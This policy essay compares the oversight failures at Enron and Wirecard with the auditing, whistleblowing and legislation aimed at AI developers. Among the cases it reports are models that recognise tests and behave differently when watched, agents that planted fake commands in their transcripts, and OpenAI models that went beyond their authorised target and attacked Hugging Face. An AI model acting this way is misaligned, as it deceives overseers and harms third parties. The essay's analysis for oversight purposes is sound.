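Their motives are more mixed. Many people take safety jobs because they worry about AI, but much of their pay comes as shares in the company they would be exposing. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people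 who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

California has partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

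Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom California's AI law protects. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone like Watkins would fit that description poorly, since she came across the Raptors while working out which assets Enron could sell. An AI engineer who stumbles on a problem in another team's work would have to rely on older laws, which mostly require a breach of the law.

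The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it sometimes protects people who go public. Congress was still considering a federal law that month.

Even a good law usually helps only after the damage is done, and the employee may have to prove why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that other employees will notice this.

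Dyck and colleagues found that 82 per cent of named employee whistleblowers said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different work. The researchers saw no sign that the protections Congress passed after Enron had brought more employees forward. Financial rewards seem to work better. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government receive between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. An AI developer that lied about safety to win a federal contract might fall under the same law, but the law offers nothing to an employee who reports a danger that involves no false claim.

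### The resignations of autumn 2026

Some insiders have gone public without any reward. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, from Digital Market Reports, says that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". In the same article, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

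Current employees of the AI companies have also become more outspoken. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Wirecard's staff did nothing like this, so AI has many more critics among its own staff. But Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show how risky it is to rely on the companies to do so. Koch's organisation supports AI whistleblowers, so it sees the cases in which speaking up went badly.

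Gill gave the Financial Times emails and an outside law firm's report, which a reporter could check against company registries and by visiting offices. Coxon and Robinson offered judgements such as "The culture is broken", which OpenAI can answer with a judgement of its own. They may well be right, and their resignations drew public attention to AI risk, but they gave outsiders little to verify.

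### Reporters and outside researchers

Journalists covering AI have a strong motive to expose wrongdoing, since Dyck and colleagues found that reporters who broke a fraud story were more likely than their coworkers to move to a better job. They have already revealed a break-in at OpenAI and tests of GPT-4 run without a required safety review. They can also find out whether a company ran a promised test, but they have no equivalent of the Manila office, because visiting a building can't show them whether a model is dangerous.

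Researchers who test released models come closer to what Chanos did, because they work from material anyone can get. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Others repeated the test within hours, and xAI changed the model's instructions.

These researchers need protection too. Developers' terms of use often forbid the probing that finds dangerous behaviour, and a company can suspend the account of anyone who does it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by developers not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. Such a promise would not cover models that companies keep for internal use.

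### Who could profit from exposing a developer?

A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If the share sells for $80 and the price then drops to $30, the seller keeps $50 minus the cost of borrowing. Profits of this kind paid for the weeks Chanos's firm spent reading footnotes that most investors skipped.

This is hard to copy in AI. Investors can't easily bet against a company whose shares don't trade publicly, and Google earns most of its money from advertising, so bad news about one model might barely move its share price. A deeper problem is that false profits hurt shareholders, so the price falls when the truth comes out, whereas a dangerous model may mostly hurt other people. If an outsider showed that a model was alarmingly good at hacking, some investors might see that as a reason to buy. The price would fall mainly if investors expected lawsuits,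 a loss of customers, or a ban like the one that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

Other people have some financial interest in finding problems:

- Rival developers have the skill, but their own models may have the same flaw.
- Insurers would have to pay for some of the harm, so they have a reason to look before they sell a policy. They would need access that only the developer can give.
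- Victims and business partners sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models attacked it. In the ACFE's cases, customers and suppliers provided almost a third of the tips.
- Bounty hunters can earn money from developers directly. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that defeated its biological safeguards, but entrants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. They could profit from finding the flaw, not from exposing it.

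A government could create a better incentive by paying outsiders who find serious flaws and letting them publish once the developer has had time to respond. This would work best for flaws that someone else can reproduce, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard. Deciding whom to pay would be much harder when the finding is an argument that a model has hidden aims.

### What an insider can't reveal

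Watkins could tell Lay that the Raptors owed $700 million, and anyone with the files could check it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent within a decade, though he judges current models to be low-risk. Hubinger has about as much access as anyone, but his figure is a personal estimate, and no file at Anthropic contains the correct one for an insider to leak.

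An insider can expose concealment and give outside scientists data they would never otherwise see, but can't tell them how a future model will behave. If honest insiders disagree about that, counting resignations won't settle it, and the count would partly reflect who can afford to leave.

Gill said that employees often have a suspicion but not the full picture or irrefutable proof, and suggested an official agency, separate from the police, where they could ask for advice. Employees of AI developers could use such an agency too. It would sometimes find a hidden test result. In other cases it would find that the developer had hidden nothing and that nobody knew whether the employee's concern was correct.

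## Can an audit settle a question that nobody yet knows how to measure?

In June 2020 EY asked two Philippine banks whether they held Wirecard's money, and learned within days that they didn't. No bank, official or employee can tell an AI auditor whether a model is safe. The auditor can still check many of the developer's claims, but how much that helps depends on the evidence available and on whether readers of the audit understand what it did and didn't establish.

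### What a financial auditor has to work with

Financial auditors work on questions with agreed meanings, because accounting standards define what counts as cash, revenue or profit. They also set a materiality threshold, the size of error that would matter to an investor, often starting from about 5 per cent of annual pre-tax profit.

Double-entry bookkeeping also helps auditors. A company records each transaction in two places, so an invented sale normally creates an invented asset. Suppose a company makes up €10 million in commissions from a partner. Its books now show €10 million of revenue and €10 million that the partner owes. A debt that nobody pays will eventually look suspicious, so the company records that the partner has paid the money into a trust account. The books now show cash that doesn't exist, and the amount grows with every year of false sales.

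The Wirecard accounts show this pattern. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) noted that the trust balances had risen roughly in line with revenue from the Asian partners. The partners had supposedly paid about €1 billion into the trust accounts between 2016 and 2018, but KPMG saw only letters from the trustee for these payments, not bank statements. Statements from Wirecard's own bank confirmed another €85 million. A proper check of the cash would therefore also have checked several years of sales.

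### How one letter would have exposed Wirecard

PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the American audit regulator, describes how an auditor should confirm a balance with an outsider. It came too late for Wirecard and wouldn't have covered a German audit, but most of it is long-established practice. With the Singapore bank OCBC, where the trustee supposedly kept the money until late 2019, it would have worked like this:

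1. EY chooses the balance to check. Hundreds of millions of euros in somebody else's hands is an obvious choice.
2. EY finds the right office at OCBC for itself. If it used contact details from Wirecard, Wirecard could decide who answered.
3. EY writes to that office directly, ideally leaving the amount blank for the bank to fill in.
4. OCBC replies directly to EY that it has no such account.
5. EY now has an independent source that contradicts the trustee, and can't approve the accounts until someone explains where the money is.

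EY did not ask the bank OCBC to confirm Wirecard's balances for the years 2016 to 2018. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. A senior auditor at another firm called such confirmation "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

EY has said Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. But a bank can normally answer an auditor's questions if its customer agrees, and a trustee who refused would have given EY good reason to worry.

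The trustee had already told EY the truth by accident. In March 2016 he wrote that he had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015, although the accounts showed about €150 million. EY could have asked the bank about the contradiction, but it asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the letter covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. It arrived the same day, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023).

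Four years later, asking the bank directly got an answer quickly. The chief executive of Bank of the Philippine Islands learned of a Wirecard deposit certificate on 15 June 2020, when EY asked whether it was real. He told Reuters that it was obviously false and that a "very junior" assistant manager had signed it (*Very clear Wirecard deposit certificate was 'spurious', BPI CEO says*). Wirecard announced on 18 June that €1.9 billion was missing.

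That signature shows why it matters who at the bank replies. KPMG had seen letters from March 2020 in which two banks seemed to confirm the 2019 balances, but it wouldn't rely on them until the responsible offices had confirmed them directly. *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020) describes how, in the fraud at the Italian dairy company Parmalat, the auditors sent their request to an address that belonged to one of Parmalat's lawyers.

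American inspectors kept finding auditors who had lost control of the confirmation process, according to the Federal Register (2023). US rules did not explicitly require auditors to confirm cash, or to look it up at the source, until the 2023 standard, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*. So even though financial auditors have a reliable way to check cash, some still don't use it properly.

### What comes closest in AI

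AI auditors have partial substitutes for most of these tools.

| Financial audit | Nearest equivalent in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting standards | Developers' safety policies and the EU's Code of Practice | An agreed measure of "safe enough" |
| Materiality threshold, chosen by the auditor | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Independence, as developers mostly choose their own |
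| Double-entry records | Activity logs and records of computing use | A matching record that the developer doesn't control |
| A bank that confirms a balance | An auditor who repeats the developer's tests | Proof that the test measures the real danger |

Computing records come closest to double-entry bookkeeping, because the total has to equal the sum of its uses. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 100 days, or one million chip-days. Its logs show 600,000 for serving customers, 250,000 for training models known to the auditor and 100,000 for experiments. The auditor can ask whether idle time, poor record-keeping or an undisclosed model accounts for the other 50,000.

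If the developer rents its chips, the provider's bills give an outside check on the total amount of computing, though not necessarily on what it was used for. A company with its own data centres, such as Google, has no such bills. Brundage and colleagues think computing records are hard to audit well, and expect auditors to take them on trust in all but the most demanding audits.

Repeating a developer's tests is easier. If a developer reports that its model solved 12 per cent of a set of hacking problems, an auditor with the same model and problems can check whether the figure is about right, which would catch an invented score. The auditor can also catch a substituted model by comparing the statistical patterns in its answers with those of the public model. But a repeated test settles only whether the score is right, and the score may be a poor measure of the danger, whereas OCBC's reply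 would have settled what investors needed to know, which was whether the money existed.

### Why a test can reveal an ability but not rule one out

A test can show that a model is able to write working malicious software. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Most tests of dangerous abilities therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do.

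Repeating a test helps, but ruling out a low success rate takes many repetitions. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to do something dangerous 100 times and the model fails every time. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^100, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent. The evaluator can therefore rule out only success rates above 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 straight failures.

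Even that limit holds only for the same model with the same instructions and tools. Financial auditors also sample, but from a finished list of the year's transactions. Nobody has a list of everything people will ask a model to do next year, so an evaluator can't draw a representative sample.

New tools can also give a model abilities after its evaluators have finished. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that combined many copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Nobody had tested the underlying models for this, because people assumed a text-only model couldn't do it.

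Audit findings about AI can go out of date faster than findings about a company's accounts. A company's cash balance on 31 December remains a fact about that date, whatever it spends in January. But a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools in an afternoon, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

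Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A perfect score on a hacking test shows a model's minimum ability, but not how far the model exceeds it or whether the next model is better.

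OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. A thorough audit takes months, so the audited model may no longer be the company's main one by the time the auditor reports. Even people who only read the documents are taking short cuts. Because system cards now appear so often, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a card of more than 200 pages, concentrates on what had changed.

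### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bank balance, a model's behaviour may change because an auditor is examining it. Developers call this problem evaluation awareness, meaning that a model shows signs of having recognised that it is in a test.

Several system cards from 2026 report that models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. It also reported significant rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which didn't always put it into words. OpenAI listed test awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of it, according to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

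Awareness that a model puts into words is the less troubling kind, because evaluators can count those cases and treat them with caution. They can't easily do that when the model gives no sign. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on whom they seemed to be dealing with, even when the task was the same. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, and newer ones no longer do so visibly, as Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

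Good test results can be hard to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra may have learned to stay within its limits, which would be a real improvement, but it could also have scored zero because it recognised the kind of situation in which it was supposed to stay within them.

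Saying that the model itself is concealing something would usually be too strong. Deliberate concealment means hiding something one knows to be true, and a model that answers more carefully when a prompt looks like an exam may have nothing to hide. It may have learned the habit in training. The agents at OpenAI that put fake commands into their transcripts came closer to concealment, because they changed the record that people would later read. But those small experiments are weak evidence of a lasting hidden aim.

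A model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use, which is a problem for an auditor even if the mismatch comes from habit and not from an intent to conceal. If a model were concealing something, the usual remedies for fraud would do little, because the developer's staff could be among those deceived. In that case no employee could report it and prosecutors would have no one to charge.

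Auditors have some ways to work around this problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what models do outside tests. Steinhardt objected that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. I think both are right, because auditors can use samples to check whether a test result holds in practice and tests to look for dangers that haven't occurred yet.

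Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and found signs that, when the model took reckless or destructive actions, it represented them internally as transgressive. This evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes, just as a bank's records don't depend on what its customer writes. But reading a model's internals takes a lot of interpretation, and an evaluator who can only send prompts can't do it.

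### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's access and time limit what an audit can establish. Brundage and colleagues try to show those limits with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their dates and costs for the levels are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two assume that serious investment starts soon.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Readiness and cost |
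|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts through an API and some internal information | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, logs and staff | Sloppiness; hand-picked results; staff ignoring policy | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
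| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

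EY's work on Wirecard's trust accounts from 2016 to 2018 would fit the lowest assurance level, AAL-1, where auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. Investors thought they were getting much stronger assurance.

AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out significant deception, even by a rich company that took every chance to cheat. Such deception includes hidden training runs, secret versions of a model without its safeguards, and selective disclosure. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

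Nobody can do this yet, because much of the equipment is missing. Every data centre would need logs that no one could alter unnoticed and chips that could prove what they had run. Inspectors would have to take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams would have to work independently and without shared tools, and governments would probably have to take part. AVERI's pilot with Google covers only a small part of this.

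The levels mainly measure how far an auditor can trust the company's account of itself. Brundage and colleagues state that even AAL-3 would leave some uncertainty about unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. Better auditing tools would have completely solved the problem at Wirecard, but they can solve only part of the problem of overseeing AI developers.

### Checking conduct when nobody can measure the risk

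Defenders of AI auditing reasonably reply that auditors can check what a developer did, even if they can't measure the risk that remains. They can find out whether it ran the tests it promised, reported bad results as well as good ones, and followed its own rules before releasing a model. An auditor at AAL-2 might say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Each statement is either true or false, and the public currently has little way of checking them.

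Manheim and colleagues make a similar case for auditing the whole process of development. Inspectors can't tell whether a drug or a nuclear plant is safe by looking at the finished product, so they also oversee how companies design and make it. Manheim and colleagues would also have developers predict a model's abilities before training it, so that auditors could compare the predictions with the results. I find this their most useful proposal because it gives auditors a record to judge. If a developer keeps underestimating its models, outsiders should put less weight on its assurance that the next one is low-risk.

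Some checks need no access to the model. A centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The stated aim of Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to evaluate the models.

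Enron shows how checking only procedure can fail. Many of its partnerships passed the 3 per cent ownership test on paper, while Enron carried nearly all the risk. An auditor who asked only whether Enron had followed the procedure could have approved most of them. Drug inspectors know that the procedures they enforce are connected to safety, because clinical trials and patients' results have shown it. For AI, that connection is partly a guess. Checking conduct is still worth doing, since a developer that breaks its own rules deserves less trust than one that keeps them, but passing the check doesn't show that an unknown risk is low.

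### How a limited finding becomes false reassurance

Companies have an interest in making a limited finding sound broader than it is, as Wirecard did on the morning KPMG's report arrived. Eckert and Amann reported for Reuters that the shares were down only 2 per cent in early trading but dropped sharply once investors could read KPMG's own words.

Wirecard then claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published on 3 May, that the third-party revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit. The supporting documents it listed included contracts, statements and confirmations from the partners and trustees. KPMG had explicitly called this kind of evidence insufficient for its investigation. Less than seven weeks later, Wirecard announced that the €1.9 billion was missing.

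A developer could mislead people about an AI audit without misquoting it. In a sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, the auditor "found no evidence" in three weeks of testing through an API that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That wording is careful, but a press release could easily shorten it to "independent auditors found no evidence of danger". An auditor might also correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled while the company runs a riskier model internally, as OpenAI did with its research model before the attack on Hugging Face.

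This is more pressing because the White House requires each of the six companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. A company could probably meet that requirement with an audit at AAL-1. All six could then truthfully say they were externally audited, and most people would not know how little that might mean.

Auditors can reduce the danger by publishing their own summary, with the model version, the dates, the level of assurance and what they didn't test. They could also replace "no evidence" with an upper limit, such as "The model failed all 300 attempts, so its success rate in this set-up is probably below 1 per cent". That is more informative, and readers are more likely to ask about other set-ups.

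Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. Investors treat that as very bad news because nearly every other company has a clean opinion. An AI auditor asked whether a frontier model is safe might often have to decline too. But if every developer received that answer, it would embarrass none of them, and the public might soon stop noticing it.

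## Would the reforms that followed the frauds work for AI?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to Enron and an even larger accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom. The act changed who checks auditors, who hires them and what else they may sell to the companies they audit. Most plans for auditing AI developers borrow from the act, so its record is evidence of whether those plans could work.

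### What Congress changed

The act has five main remedies:

- A public board oversees auditors. Before 2002 accounting firms reviewed one another, and a month after Enron's bankruptcy Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte. Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members the SEC appoints. Its inspectors re-examine a sample of each firm's audits, and it can fine auditors or bar them. Its money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, not from the accounting firms.
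- Auditors may not sell certain other services to audit clients, such as designing their accounting systems or running their internal audits. They can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can keep the client indefinitely.
- A committee of independent directors, not the executives, hires, pays and dismisses the auditor.
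- The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the accounts. Wilfully signing a false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Some of these reforms would have changed little at Enron. Duncan took over the audit in 1997, so a five-year limit would not have removed him before the collapse. Enron's audit committee already consisted of outside directors, and its chairman was a retired accounting professor.

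Outside inspection had a better chance of working. An inspector who compared Andersen's files with Carl Bass's own notes could have found that the audit team had recorded him as agreeing with accounting he had opposed.

### Did the reforms work?

The overall effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is hard to determine because the act changed so much at once and applied to every listed company in America. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but they could not show that the act was the cause or that its benefits exceeded its costs.

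The evidence is best for inspections. Many companies listed in America have foreign auditors, and for years some countries refused to let the PCAOB's inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors who could face an inspection were more likely than those who couldn't to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections of their auditors began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

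The other remedies have less support. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used the PCAOB's own data and found little sign that audits got worse over a partner's term or improved when a new partner arrived. Certification has rarely sent anyone to prison. The first chief executive tried for false certification, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted by a jury in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

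The act also made companies assess their own internal controls, and larger ones must get an auditor's opinion on them. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. This is discouraging for the White House accord, under which outside auditors judge whether a developer's controls are working as intended.

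Inspected auditors still make many serious mistakes. In 39 per cent of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, compared with 46 per cent the year before. For the American practices of the four largest firms, the figure was 20 per cent, down from 26. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were false. But these firms have had detailed standards and regular inspections for two decades, and AI auditors have neither.

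Auditors have also cheated on inspections. From 2015 KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it revise those files first. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. An AI developer that obtained an evaluator's test prompts could similarly prepare its model for the test.

The board has proved politically vulnerable. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC could remove the board's members at will, and the SEC has pushed out the chair after each of the last two changes of president. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The provision failed because Senate rules didn't allow it in a budget bill. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent and, at the start of that year, appointed a new chair and several new members.

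### Wirecard collapsed under similar rules

The European Union had adopted most of these remedies by 2016. It required public oversight of auditors and regular changes of audit partner, banned many consulting services and capped the fees for others. Unlike Congress, it also made companies change their audit firm after ten years, although countries could allow extensions.

These reforms did not protect Wirecard's investors. The audit partners who signed Wirecard's accounts changed during the fraud, but their successors also gave clean opinions. Wirecard's supervisory board had no audit committee until 2019, because German law let the full board do the committee's work.

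Germany's audit regulator, Apas, had its own conflict of interest. Its head told the Bundestag's inquiry in December 2020 that he had bought and sold Wirecard shares that spring, while Apas was looking into EY's audits of the company. He soon lost the post. In 2021 Germany set a strict ten-year limit on how long a firm can audit the same company, raised the caps on auditors' liability and gave BaFin the power to examine company accounts directly.

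These rules governed who audited Wirecard and what else the auditor could sell. EY's most damaging failure was not writing to a bank in Singapore to confirm the cash Wirecard claimed to hold there, and an independent auditor can make the same mistake.

### The AI version of each remedy

| Remedy | AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public board over auditors | A licence for AI auditors, or an "auditor of auditors" | Few agreed standards to inspect against |
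| Limits on consulting | No financial ties between auditor and developer | Big professional firms are often customers or partners of developers |
| Partner rotation | Regular changes of the evaluator's lead staff | Hardly any spare specialists |
| Independent audit committee | The board committees promised in the White House accord | Directors may not understand the findings |
| Executive certification | A chief executive's signature on the risk report | Nobody can certify an unknown risk |

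Certification may suit AI better than its record in finance suggests. A chief executive could certify that the company ran every test it had promised, reported every serious incident it knew of and left nothing out of the public report that would change a reader's conclusion. These are factual claims, whereas no chief executive could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. The threat of prison would give the chief executive a reason to ask staff about these claims before signing, rather than avoid finding out and plead ignorance afterwards, as executives sometimes do.

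### Illinois and other states

In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. California set up a register of AI auditors and banned anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia asked a legislative commission to work out how the state could license AI auditors.

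Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist". That is only slightly exaggerated. Evaluators exist, but they lack the common training, qualifying exam and settled standards that accountants had long before Enron.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives) for public comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Under the draft, the head of CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), and frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one to audit them twice a year.

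The IVO's lead auditor would sign a statement that the report omitted nothing important and that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. If a later discovery showed that an earlier finding was no longer valid, the IVO would have seven days to tell the government. The deadline is sensible because findings about AI go out of date quickly.

Obernolte and Trahan developed the auditing part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create two kinds of audit:

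1. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and has more than $50 million in revenue, would hire an outsider each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.
2. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion, and has more than $5 billion in revenue, would also hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, including for models that it uses only internally.

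The first audit is much like checking that a company followed its procedures. The second is much harder, because the bill defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and financial auditors don't have to weigh a company's benefits against its harms.

The FRONTIER Act corrects a flaw in the June draft. Under the draft, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if the IVO had warned about them and the developer had done nothing. Under the Act, the IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO would therefore have more reason to report problems in writing, which Andersen's Houston office had little reason to do.

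An IVO's findings could also lead to quick action. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. The secretary's power to suspend a model therefore matters as much as the audit.

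OpenAI supports the bill, according to Rubio-Licht. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, US policy director at Brundage's institute AVERI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further improvements. Purser had been more critical of the June draft. AVERI exists to promote auditing, so its approval of the auditing provisions is unsurprising.

The House moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and records its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. A month later, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that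 none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

If the FRONTIER Act passes, it will stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of its targets. A single national rule would spare developers several overlapping audits. But the largest developers' duty to undergo the second audit would start only after the government had licensed an IVO with room for a client, so if it licensed none, they would escape that audit.

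### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. Under this bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

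The case against requiring licences is reasonable. They could keep capable newcomers out of a field that badly needs more people, and they would give the government power over evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. An administration could threaten to revoke an evaluator's licence for criticising a favoured company.

Without licences, though, it is harder to remove a bad evaluator. A developer could keep hiring one whose work everyone else had stopped trusting, and truthfully say it had an outside audit. Requiring a court order before the government can act also protects a developer from a minister with a grudge, but a court may take too long to prevent harm from a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first but requires it to justify its order at a hearing afterwards.

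### What "independent" means in the White House accord

Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord six companies signed in September requires an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't define independence. It also doesn't specify who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Congress banned this kind of self-review for financial auditors in 2002.

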